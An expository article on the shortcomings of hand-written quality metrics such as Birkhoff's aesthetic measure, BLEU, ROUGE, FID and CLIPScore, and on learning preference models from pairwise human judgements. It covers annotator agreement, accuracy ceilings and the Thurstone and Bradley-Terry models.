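# Learning human preference models from pairwise judgements to replace hand-written quality metrics in open-ended generation

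## Hand-written quality metrics and the argument for replacing them

In open-ended generation, a computer program produces work such as stories, pictures, tunes or research ideas, for which many different outputs are good and none is the correct one. Two excellent stories about a stolen bicycle, for example, may have nothing else in common. The program's developers still need some measure of quality to tell whether a change made the outputs better or worse.

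A hand-written metric is a quality score whose formula its designers chose instead of fitting it to people's judgements of quality. The alternative is to fit a model to those judgements. A person compares two outputs for the same prompt (the instruction or opening text that the program works from) and picks the better one. That choice is a pairwise judgement, and a model fitted to predict such judgements is a preference model. In most of the literature, it is called a reward model when developers use its score for training.

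Both kinds of score are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for the thing one cares about. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) counted ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, among the "rough proxies for what we really care about". Researchers often judge a proxy by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the metric or model picks the output that people picked. Guessing gives 50%. Where several people have judged the same pair, the majority's choice can serve as the right answer. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used this method and broke ties in the metric's scores at random.

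### What a quality score is for

The most familiar use of quality metrics is comparing systems. Around 2000, teams building translation software wanted to see the effect of each day's changes, but human evaluation could take weeks or months. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed their metric as a substitute for human judges when a team needed quick or frequent evaluations. Metrics can also filter training data. According to Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used a predictor of aesthetic appeal to screen its training images.

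Best-of-N selection applies the score later, when the program is already in use: it generates N outputs, say sixteen, and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and turns the score into a reward, so that training adjusts the program's parameters to raise the reward it earns on average. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, maximise this average, which written out as a sum is

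$$\sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance of drawing the prompt $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the program under training answers it with the output $y$, and $r$ is the reward. Nothing in the expression depends on where $r$ comes from. Earlier researchers had put hand-written metrics there, and Ziegler and colleagues list several: BLEU for translation, ROUGE for summaries, rules of music theory for melodies, event detectors for stories.

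Errors in a metric do more harm when it is used for selection or training than when it is used to compare systems. A score with random errors can still rank two systems correctly over a thousand outputs, because the errors mostly cancel. Selection and training favor the outputs with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high because of errors.

### Birkhoff's aesthetic measure

Attempts to write a formula for beauty are older than any program that could use one. The American mathematician George David Birkhoff published the best-known in his 1933 book *Aesthetic Measure*. He set himself the problem, which Garabedian (1934), in *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure*, quotes in a review of the book, of defining an order $O$ and a complexity $C$ for each class of objects so that their ratio gives the aesthetic measure:

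$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

Complexity stands for the effort of attention that an object demands, and order for the harmony or symmetry that repays the effort.

Polygons show how much a designer has to decide before the ratio yields a number. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, gives the formula for them as

$$M = \frac{V + E + R + HV - F}{C}$$

$C$ is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie. $V$ is 1 if the figure is symmetrical about a vertical axis. $E$ (at most 1) represents visual balance, $R$ (at most 3) grows with the number of rotations that map the figure onto itself, and $HV$ (at most 2) is higher when edges follow a regular grid. $F$ subtracts up to 2 points for faults such as angles under 20 degrees. An upright square has $C = 4$ and an order of 1 + 1 + 2 + 2, so $M$ = 6/4 = 1.5. An equilateral triangle scores (1 + 1 + 1.5)/3, or 7/6, and a six-pointed star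 standing on one point scores 6/6 = 1. No polygon scores higher than the upright square. Birkhoff noticed this "theorem" and remarked that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

Birkhoff's arithmetic is exact, but he chose the rules behind it himself. The formula gives no credit for parallel edges or for symmetry about a horizontal axis. It counts two corners as too close together if the gap is less than a tenth of the greatest distance between corners, a threshold Birkhoff seems to have set mainly because he needed one. Garabedian accepted the formula for polygons and ornaments but was much less happy with the chapters on music. He thought the formula only rationalised rules that musicians had already drawn from the masters, and that it left out the effect of silence, which is obvious in the opening movement of Beethoven's Fifth.

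Psychologists soon began testing the measure by asking volunteers which shapes they preferred and comparing the answers with $M$. Douchová reports that the results usually went against the theory. She also records a defence from a 1968 survey of these studies, which pointed out that they had measured personal preference, whereas Birkhoff meant to capture only an object's formal properties and had deliberately set aside its associations for the viewer. That may rescue the theory as an account of form, but it does not help anyone who wants a score that tracks what people like.

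Even the direction of the complexity term was in dispute. The psychologist Eysenck ran a series of experiments on the model and concluded, as *On the mathematics of beauty* (2017) recounts, that complexity should raise the measure, giving $M = O \times C$. The ratio has had a long life anyway. *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Symbolic Homophony Music Scores* (2023) rates sheet music by dividing a weighted sum of harmony and symmetry by a weighted sum of entropy and a second complexity term. (If a researcher set those weights by fitting them to listeners' judgements, the result would no longer be a hand-written metric, though the formula would look the same.)

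Hübner and Ufken (2023), in *On the beauty of vases*, tested Birkhoff's $M$ on drawings of 25 simple vases that differed in width and in the curvature of the outline. They asked 60 people, most of them students, to rate how much they liked each vase, and the average ratings give an order. The correlation between $M$ and the average ratings was 0.20, which with 25 vases is indistinguishable from zero. For vases, Birkhoff counted proportions of exactly 1:1 or 1:2 and gave no credit for near misses, so $M$ took only two values across the set. A later variant with a tolerance margin reached a correlation of 0.48.

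The participants did have some common taste to predict, since each person's ratings correlated 0.64, on average, with the mean of everyone else's. A regression on curvature and width accounted for 96% of the variance in the average ratings. Hübner and Ufken fitted nine coefficients to only 25 averages and did not test the equation on new vases, so that figure may overstate how well it predicts. Still, it suggests that the shapes contained the relevant information and that Birkhoff's way of counting ratios missed it.

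### Word overlap: BLEU and ROUGE

Writers of metrics for text mostly compared the output with a reference, an answer that a competent person had already written, rather than defining quality directly. For translation, Papineni and colleagues state that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human translation, the better it is.

BLEU measures closeness by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. With simple counting, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat", because all seven of its words occur in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count of each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the score drops to 2/7. The precision $p_n$ is the total number of clipped matches in a test collection divided by the total number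 of n-grams in the candidates.

Very short outputs need a separate correction, since the two-word candidate "of the" can match a long reference perfectly. BLEU multiplies by a brevity penalty, $BP$, which depends on the total length $c$ of the candidates and the total length $r$ of the references closest to them in length:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

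A system whose translations run to half the proper length keeps only $e^{-1}$, about 37%, of its score.

ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, turns the question round and asks how much of the reference turns up in the candidate. In its basic form, for n-grams $g$,

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(\text{count}_{\text{candidate}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)}$$

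If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and $n = 1$, the metric counts matching single words. The candidate "the mat sat on the cat" swaps the cat and the mat, but it contains all six words of the reference, including both uses of "the", so it scores 6/6 = 1.0. The candidate "a feline rested on the rug" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only "on" and one "the", so it scores 2/6 = 0.33. Many people report the average of this recall and the matching precision, which gives the same scores here because all three sentences have six words.

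Matching longer units of text helps less than one might hope. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two sentences share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, even if other words come between them.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mat sat on the cat | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| a feline rested on the rug | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

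The absurd sentence loses some marks for its word order, but it stays well ahead on all three.

### What a reference-based score assumes

A score of this kind relies on the assumptions that good answers are similar enough for one or a few to represent the rest, and that none is much better than the reference.

The assumption is plausible for translation, because the source sentence fixes who did what to whom, and most competent translators will reproduce the names, the numbers and many of the phrases. Papineni and colleagues knew that a sentence usually has many perfect translations, so they allowed several references per sentence and intended BLEU to match human judgements only when averaged over a whole test collection. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores lower on a sentence if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but over hundreds of sentences, with references by several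 translators, these losses should affect all systems equally. In their own test, BLEU ranked three commercial translation systems and two human translators in the same order as the human judges did.

Even a human translator can score low, and the score depends on the number of references. On about 500 sentences of news, the same human translation scored 0.35 out of 1 against four references and 0.26 against two, because the second test had fewer alternative wordings to match.

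Now suppose the task is to write the story about the stolen bicycle. The prompt fixes almost nothing, so a reference story is only one of an enormous number of possible stories. Another good story will mainly share with it the words common to all English prose, and adding three more references will hardly change that. Any other overlap is mostly luck or a sign that the candidate copied the reference's plot, which the prompt didn't require.

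Image captioning is more open-ended than translation but less so than fiction, and the weakness of reference-based metrics begins to show there. When Hessel and colleagues scored pairs of human-written captions, BLEU agreed with the majority of judges in 90.6% of pairs where one caption was wrong for the image, but in only 60.4% where both were right. Some of that drop may reflect disagreement among the judges, who have less to agree on when both captions are correct. Comparing captions with references is much better for detecting wrong ones than for ranking correct ones, and evaluating open-ended generation mostly involves ranking acceptable outputs.

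The assumption that no output can be better than the reference can also fail. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarising model on human preferences, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written references. ROUGE cannot measure this improvement because it gives the top score to the reference itself.

### Log probability

A language model can score a text without any reference. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

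$$\log \rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \log \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Dividing by $n$ keeps long texts from scoring lower merely because they are long. The model was trained on good and bad text alike, and never on human judgements of quality, so the score counts as a hand-written metric.

It detects garbled text fairly well, but it is a flawed measure of quality because it rewards predictable wording and may penalise a brilliant image exactly as much as a typing error. A word to which the model assigned a probability of 0.001 loses 6.9 points (in natural logarithms), about as much as ten consecutive words with a probability of 0.5 each.

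*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of experiments with poems and folk tunes in 2019 and 2020, describes the results of training for likelihood alone. The model produced text about as good as its corpus on average, and long samples tended to decay into repetition. Beam search, which looks for word sequences with high total probability, could make the repetition start sooner, which suggests that more probable text is not necessarily better.

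Using likelihood to measure quality also has technical problems for images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, point out that the likelihood of an image generator depends heavily on assumptions about noise in the real data, and that a few samples can dominate it.

### FID and CLIPScore: designed formulas over learned features

Heusel and colleagues proposed a different measure for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID. One runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a neural network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs, and keeps the vector of numbers that the network computes for each image. Each set then has a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and FID is the distance between the two bell-shaped distributions with those means and covariances:

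$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and a lower FID is better. To test the metric, Heusel and colleagues distorted images with increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily.

FID applies the logic of BLEU to whole collections instead of single answers. The real images are the reference, and a generator scores well if its output as a whole resembles them. FID has no value for a single picture, so it cannot choose between two pictures and has no pairwise accuracy in the ordinary sense. It also requires a set of real images. Wu and colleagues wanted to compute FID for pictures made from users' own prompts, including oil-painted portraits and cyborgs, but no set of real counterparts existed. They therefore had to take 10,000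 prompts, find the nearest image to each in a large web collection, and use those images as the reference.

CLIPScore does work on single pictures. It builds on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web to give matching images and captions similar vectors. For an image vector $\mathbf{v}$ and a caption vector $\mathbf{c}$, Hessel and colleagues define

$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0)$$

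CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 because the values seen in practice ran from about 0 to about 0.4, and multiplying spreads them over the range from 0 to 1. The score was designed for judging captions, but researchers working on image generators later used it to judge pictures against a fixed text. In both uses it measures whether the words and image match, but not whether the picture looks good.

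Neither metric is hand-written in the way that Birkhoff's was. Nobody wrote down what the Inception or CLIP vectors should contain; the networks learned that from data. But the data were class labels and captions, not judgements of quality, and people designed the last step, so by the definition above both still fall on the hand-written side. How thin the line is becomes clear from the score that Wu and colleagues built for themselves:

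$$\text{HPS}(\text{img}, \text{txt}) = 100 \cos(\text{enc}_v(\text{img}),\, \text{enc}_t(\text{txt}))$$

Apart from the constant and the cut-off at zero, this formula is the same as CLIPScore's. But Wu and colleagues first retrained the CLIP encoders on 25,205 choices that users had made between images for the same prompt, which makes their score a preference model. The two kinds of score differ in where their weights came from, which the formula doesn't show.

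### Where written metrics remain sound

Some requirements are rules already, and for those a written rule is the right instrument. If a summary must stay under 100 words, counting the words settles the matter, and a preference model could at best learn to imitate the count, with mistakes. The same goes for format: a file either parses or it does not, and a sonnet has fourteen lines. Tests with checkable answers belong here too. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it. In such cases there is hardly a gap between the score and the thing one wants, at least as long as one wants only that. (Passing every test does not make code pleasant to read.)

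A hand-written rule can fail without warning when it is applied to different material. Ziegler and colleagues had people judge short continuations of passages from books. To make the judging easier, they wanted each continuation to end at a full stop, so the training code gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation that lacked one in the right range. This was a crude but workable test for the end of a sentence in English prose. The experimenter behind *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* then reused the code on tunes in ABC notation, a way of writing music as plain text, where most pieces contain no full stops. Every tune scored −1, and training was impossible until the rule was removed. The bug was easy to fix once found, but the experimenter called it the most frustrating one in the code.

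### The argument for replacement

The case for putting preference models in the place of hand-written metrics in open-ended generation is a chain of claims:

1. Quality in open-ended generation resists a formula.
2. People can compare two outputs reliably.
3. Their comparisons can be summarised as a score.
4. A fitted model predicts new comparisons better than formulas do.
5. The score survives being optimised.
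6. Averaging over people loses nothing important.
7. What people choose is what they value.

If all seven hold, a preference model's score is the better measure of quality, and developers should use it wherever they now use a formula.

The metrics above bear on premise 1, which *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* states outright as "You can't write a simple rule defining good poetry or music". Their record supports the premise. Birkhoff's ratio predicted people's preferences badly. The overlap metrics work only when good answers resemble one another, which they don't in fiction. Log probability rewards predictable output, FID measures resemblance to a reference set, and CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption. In *Complexity, Neuroaesthetics, and Computational Aesthetic Evaluation*, Galanter (2009) wrote that attempts to build programs that make aesthetic judgements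 had "so far mostly failed". But these failures don't prove that no formula exists, and a preference model is itself a formula, with millions of coefficients that nobody chose by hand. The premise therefore has to mean that people cannot write the formula down in advance, without consulting anyone's judgements.

The argument for replacing hand-written metrics is stronger for some outputs than for others. In the vase study, a short equation in two variables fit closely once its coefficients had been estimated from ratings, and a designer with a good eye could conceivably have guessed something near it. But those vases differed only in width and curvature. It is hard to imagine anyone guessing an equivalent equation for short stories, or even naming its variables.

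Premise 1 gives a reason to look for an alternative to a formula, and the other six have to show that a preference model is a suitable one. How many of those six a developer needs depends on how the model will be used. Premise 5 is necessary for a team that uses the score as a reward, but not for one that only compares finished systems, none of them trained on the score. A writer who fits a model to their own choices, for their own use, doesn't need premise 6. Premise 7 is harder to avoid, because even a model that predicted every choice correctly would still be modelling only choices.

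## What a pairwise judgement measures

Premise 2 in the argument for replacement is that people can compare two outputs reliably. This means that a judge would make the same choice if asked again a week later, and that most other people would make it too. Both conditions sometimes fail. Disagreement between people matters a good deal here because developers fit a preference model to people's choices and then test it on more of their choices, and no single answer can match everyone when people disagree.

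### What people see and what they record

In a typical task, an annotator (a person who supplies judgements) sees a prompt, two outputs and an instruction. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators read a description and chose which of two images matched it better, or said they had no clear preference. They had to judge only the match. Schwarz, Wieschollek and Lensch (2016), in *Will People Like Your Image?*, asked which of two photographs was "aesthetically more pleasing" and allowed no ties. The same two pictures could get opposite answers to those questions, so a pairwise judgement is hard to interpret without its instruction.

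Both studies randomised the positions of the images so that a habit of picking the left-hand one would not be mistaken for a preference. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings, and each expert chose the painting labelled A between 53% and 70% of the time. These rates could reflect a bias towards one side, or the better paintings may have been on that side more often.

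A tie option lets people avoid guessing when they have no preference, but some use it more readily than others. Among the same 15 experts, the share of judgements marked as ties ranged from zero to 26%. In *Rating vs. Preference*, Yannakakis and Hallam separated two kinds of tie that a single option would have combined. Players of a maze game could say that both games felt equally exciting (or frustrating, or relaxing), or that neither did.

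### Ratings, rankings, similarity and clicks

A rating puts one output on a scale, say from 1 to 5. A full ranking puts several outputs in order, so a ranking of four implies six pairwise judgements, though these aren't independent evidence because they all come from one person in one sitting. A similarity judgement measures how alike two outputs are, not which is better or whether either is good.

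Behavioural data such as upvotes and clicks are cheaper to collect than any of these because people leave them for their own reasons, but someone who clicked on one picture may never have seen the other. Schwarz and colleagues collected 380,000 photographs from Flickr and scored each by dividing the logarithm of its "faves" (the number of users who had marked it as a favourite) by the logarithm of its views. A photograph with 10 faves from 100 views scores 0.5, as does one with 100 faves from 10,000 views.

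They then tested the score against forced choices on 700 pairs, with five paid workers per pair. Workers chose the higher-scoring photograph 78% of the time when the two scores differed by more than 0.1, and 89% of the time when they differed by more than 0.4. The trace was therefore a decent guide to stated preference, at least for pairs whose scores were far apart.

### Why compare instead of rate?

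The main argument for comparisons is that they don't require people to share a scale. *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), a short review of research on user surveys, gives the example of two people who find a device equally easy to use, one of whom marks "very easy" and the other "extremely easy". Averaging their answers as numbers counts this difference in wording as a difference in ease of use. It also relies on the untested assumption that the steps on the scale are equal. Zhao and colleagues' experts rated paintings as well as comparing them, and the experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale of 1 to 5. One expert gave the extreme scores, 1 or 5, 10% of the time, and another gave them 81% of the time.

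A person's use of a scale can also drift during a session. Yannakakis and Hallam had 76 children aged 8 to 10 play pairs of 90-second versions of a bug-smashing game, in both orders. The children rated the fun of each version from 1 to 10 in half steps, and after each pair they chose the more fun of the two. They tended to give a higher rating to whichever version they played second, but their choices showed no significant effect of order.

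The ratings were equal in 35 of the 105 pairs, so they gave no preference there. In the other 70, ratings and choices had a matching coefficient of 0.857, which corresponds to 65 matches and 5 mismatches. (The paper also gives a mismatch rate of 16.6%, which doesn't fit that coefficient.) But when the children played a pair again in the other order, they reversed their choice about a third of the time. Their ratings reversed nearly half the time, which is close to chance. Some of those reversals may reflect real changes in preference, since a game can become more or less fun with practice.

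Among the 36 adults who played the maze game, ratings matched clear choices about 96% of the time for fun and 81% for anxiety. Playing order significantly affected ratings of four of the seven feelings, but none of the choices.

### What comparisons leave out

A pairwise choice doesn't record how much better the winner was. If three people mildly prefer story A and two can't stand it, A wins three votes to two. Some researchers therefore also ask annotators how strong their preference is. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), annotators stated how much they would pay to move from the worse response to the better one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained on graded preferences became appropriately less confident on subtle or ambiguous pairs. But grades bring back some of the problems of rating scales, because one annotator may say "much better" where another would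 say "slightly better".

Comparisons can also require far more judgements. Comparing every pair in a set of $n$ outputs takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgements, so 50 paintings would need 1,225 comparisons, against 50 ratings. This matters less for training a preference model, where each prompt often has only two outputs, than for ranking a fixed collection. *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset of judgements on digitally sharpened images, used comparisons only in a pilot with 50 outputs, as a reference for choosing a rating method. It then used the method that agreed more closely with the comparisons for the rest of the dataset.

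People may also notice different things when they compare two outputs than when they judge one alone. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked annotators to explain some of their judgements of chatbot answers. In one example, those who compared two answers favoured the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers singly marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the task. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters rewarding density and comparers rewarding accuracy. The two formats seem to draw attention to different qualities, but the direction of the effect is unclear.

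### Experiments with both on the same material

Zhao and colleagues' study is the most direct test of the two formats in aesthetics. It used 150 paintings in three categories, each with its own panel of five experts. Each panel rated its 50 paintings on five aspects, including brush technique and composition. After two days' rest, the panel compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same aspects.

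The experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. That gap partly reflects the amount of data, since each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons but got only one rating per expert for each aspect. A fairer test is to convert the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs by this method and on 42.4% when they compared directly. However, the experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

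Comparing took about 108 hours of expert time and rating took 7, and rating may well be the better use of each hour. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total and reached 0.91, but that correlation was with the panel's rating order, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

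Comparisons alone can put paintings in order, but they can't show whether the best one is any good. Zhao and colleagues combined comparisons with ratings. They used a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix the 1-to-5 scale, and let the comparisons determine the order of the rest. Two statistical methods for doing this produced scores that differed by only 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed paintings.

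In translation, a plain choice between two outputs loses nearly all its advantage. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three tasks done by the same professional translators: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

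| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Plain choice between two | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Most of the improvement came from marking errors with both translations in view. Simply choosing the better translation was about a third cheaper than marking errors one translation at a time, which may be the better reason to use that method.

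On 500 pairs of chatbot answers, Bansal and colleagues found that the preference implied by people's ratings matched their direct comparison only 40.6% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. People's preference reversed between formats in 14.2% of all pairs. Where both formats gave a winner, it was the same one about two times in three.

The evaluation format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one preference model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from the language model GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the answers with a reference system's, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's 39.2%, and unselected answers 33.9%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains over unselected answers were 4.3 and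 5 points, and the comparison-trained model no longer led. A test that uses comparisons therefore isn't a neutral way to decide whether comparisons make better training data.

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which participants took 10.7 seconds per comparison of paintings and 27.3 per rating, but the correlation between participants was 30% lower for comparisons. Only five people remained in the analysis, so this is weak evidence. Together with the translation results, though, it gives reason to doubt that comparing always makes people agree more. Premise 2 is safest in a weaker form, which is that comparisons remove differences in how people use a scale but leave other disagreement.

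### Agreement as a ceiling

How often people agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people chose which of two captions fitted its image better, and pairs of them agreed 95% of the time on average. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an agreement rate of 73% for judgements of the quality of answers to general instructions.

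Some disagreement comes from individuals contradicting themselves. Zhao and colleagues gave each expert 30 repeated pairs, and the experts made the same judgement again between 78% and 93% of the time. Removing a few careless annotators is unlikely to fix this. In ratings of potentially harmful content, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators. Other disagreement reflects stable differences in taste, which a model could predict only if given information about who was judging.

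Now take a model that doesn't know who is judging. Suppose that in some pair a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular output, the favourite. Two people picked at random agree if both choose the favourite or both choose the other one:

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The best a model can do is to pick the favourite, which matches a random person's choice with probability $q$. If $q$ is the same in every pair, solving for it gives

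$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

With $A = 0.73$, $q$ is about 0.84, so a perfect model would score 84%, well above the 73% that one person scores in predicting another. The model would score higher because it would always give the popular answer, which individual people sometimes don't, so it wouldn't need superhuman taste.

But $q$ is not the same in every pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries from one dataset, where the votes split 11 to 11 on one pair and 22 to 0 on the other. If a dataset contained only these two kinds, with 46% of pairs unanimous and 54% evenly split, two people would agree on all of the first kind and half of the second. That gives 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73, the same agreement as before. A perfect model would also be right on all of the first kind and half of the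 second, so its accuracy ceiling would be 73%.

These two cases are the extremes. Let $d = 2q - 1$ be the favourite's margin of victory, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Two people agree on a pair with probability $(1+d^2)/2$, and the best model is right with probability $(1+d)/2$. Averaging over all pairs, with bars for the averages,

$$A = \frac{1 + \overline{d^2}}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1 + \bar{d}}{2}$$

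Because $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $\bar{d}$ is at least $\overline{d^2}$. And because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, $\bar{d}$ is at most $\sqrt{\overline{d^2}}$. Hence

$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting an annotator's judgements could be anywhere from 73% to 84%. A model that scores 72% could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 12 points below that limit.

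Narrowing this down takes at least four labels per pair. The chance that two people agree is $1 - 2q(1-q)$, and the chance that three all agree is $1 - 3q(1-q)$. Both depend on $q$ only through $q(1-q)$, so a third label adds no information about the mix of pairs. With four labels, 2–2 splits would make up 11% of pairs in the first case and 20% in the second.

Computing the ceiling from the labels used for testing can easily overestimate it. If three people label each item by flipping a coin, the majority's share averages 75%, although the true $q$ is one half. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this problem for emotion labels by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and testing the model on the other.

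### Reading reported accuracies

The ceiling also depends on how researchers turn people's choices into test labels. For the two cases above, the best possible pairwise accuracy is:

| Test label | Every pair splits 84–16 | 46% unanimous, 54% even |
|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | 84% | 73% |
| Majority of three people | 93% | 73% |
| Shared choice of two people, other pairs dropped | 96% | 82% |

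In both columns, dropping the pairs on which two annotators disagreed raises the ceiling by at least 9 points, with no change to the model. In the second column, the annotators agreed only by chance on more than a third of the remaining pairs.

Some researchers drop pairs on which annotators disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two collections of judgements on chatbot answers. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so accuracy measured on that release isn't comparable with accuracy measured on everything the annotators saw.

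Leaving out near-ties has a similar effect. In *Towards General Models of Player Experience*, Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021) predicted whether video game players were becoming more or less aroused, using continuous reports converted into pairs. They discarded small changes, choosing the cut-off that gave the best accuracy while keeping at least half of the comparisons. The 86% accuracy of their best models applies only to the changes they kept.

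Training on pairs with a spread of annotator agreement levels can produce a more accurate preference model than training on only the clearest pairs. Gooding and Mansoor trained models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons: those with the highest agreement between annotators, those with the lowest, a spread of levels, and a random sample. They tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. The spread gave the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set gave clearly the least accurate.

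Agreement also changed which qualities the models rewarded. Gooding and Mansoor correlated the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model tracked factual consistency much better than the model trained on the spread (0.75 against 0.35), but it was worse on coherence (0.35 against 0.54) and on whether the summary included what was important (0.51 against 0.74). A developer who keeps only the pairs that everyone agrees on may get a model that is good at spotting factual errors but less good at judging the writing.

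## Fitting a preference model to pairwise judgements

Premise 3 in the argument for replacement is that a score can summarise people's comparisons. Statisticians could find such scores long before anyone wanted to rate computer-written stories. They started with an easier problem, in which people repeatedly compare items from a short, fixed list.

### Thurstone's model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone considered how people compare items such as handwriting specimens and children's drawings. A person who compares the same two specimens several times doesn't always choose the same one. Thurstone took this to mean that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever seems better at that moment.

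Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the typical values for two specimens. If the fluctuations are independent and follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_A - S_B}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sqrt{2}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two fluctuations. Working backwards, a share of judgements gives a distance. If A wins 80% of the time, it lies 1.19 units above B.

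This is the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". In his fuller versions, judgements of an ambiguous specimen can vary more than judgements of a clear one, and a judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens at once. All five cases describe one person judging repeatedly, or a group that behaves like one person. Thurstone thought it was safe to apply them to a group unless it was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

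### The Bradley-Terry model

Most preference models now use a logistic curve instead of the normal one. Ernst Zermelo devised this version in the 1920s to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item has a score $s$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If we write an item's strength, as Zermelo called it, as $\pi = e^{s}$, the same probability is $\pi_A/(\pi_A + \pi_B)$. The difference $s_A - s_B$ is therefore the logarithm of the odds that A beats B.

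Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 judgements and B beats C in 7 of 10. The odds are 8 to 2 and 7 to 3, so the score gaps are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln(7/3) = 0.85. Nobody has compared A with C, but the odds multiply to 28 to 3, so the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Thurstone's formula predicts 91% from the same judgements.

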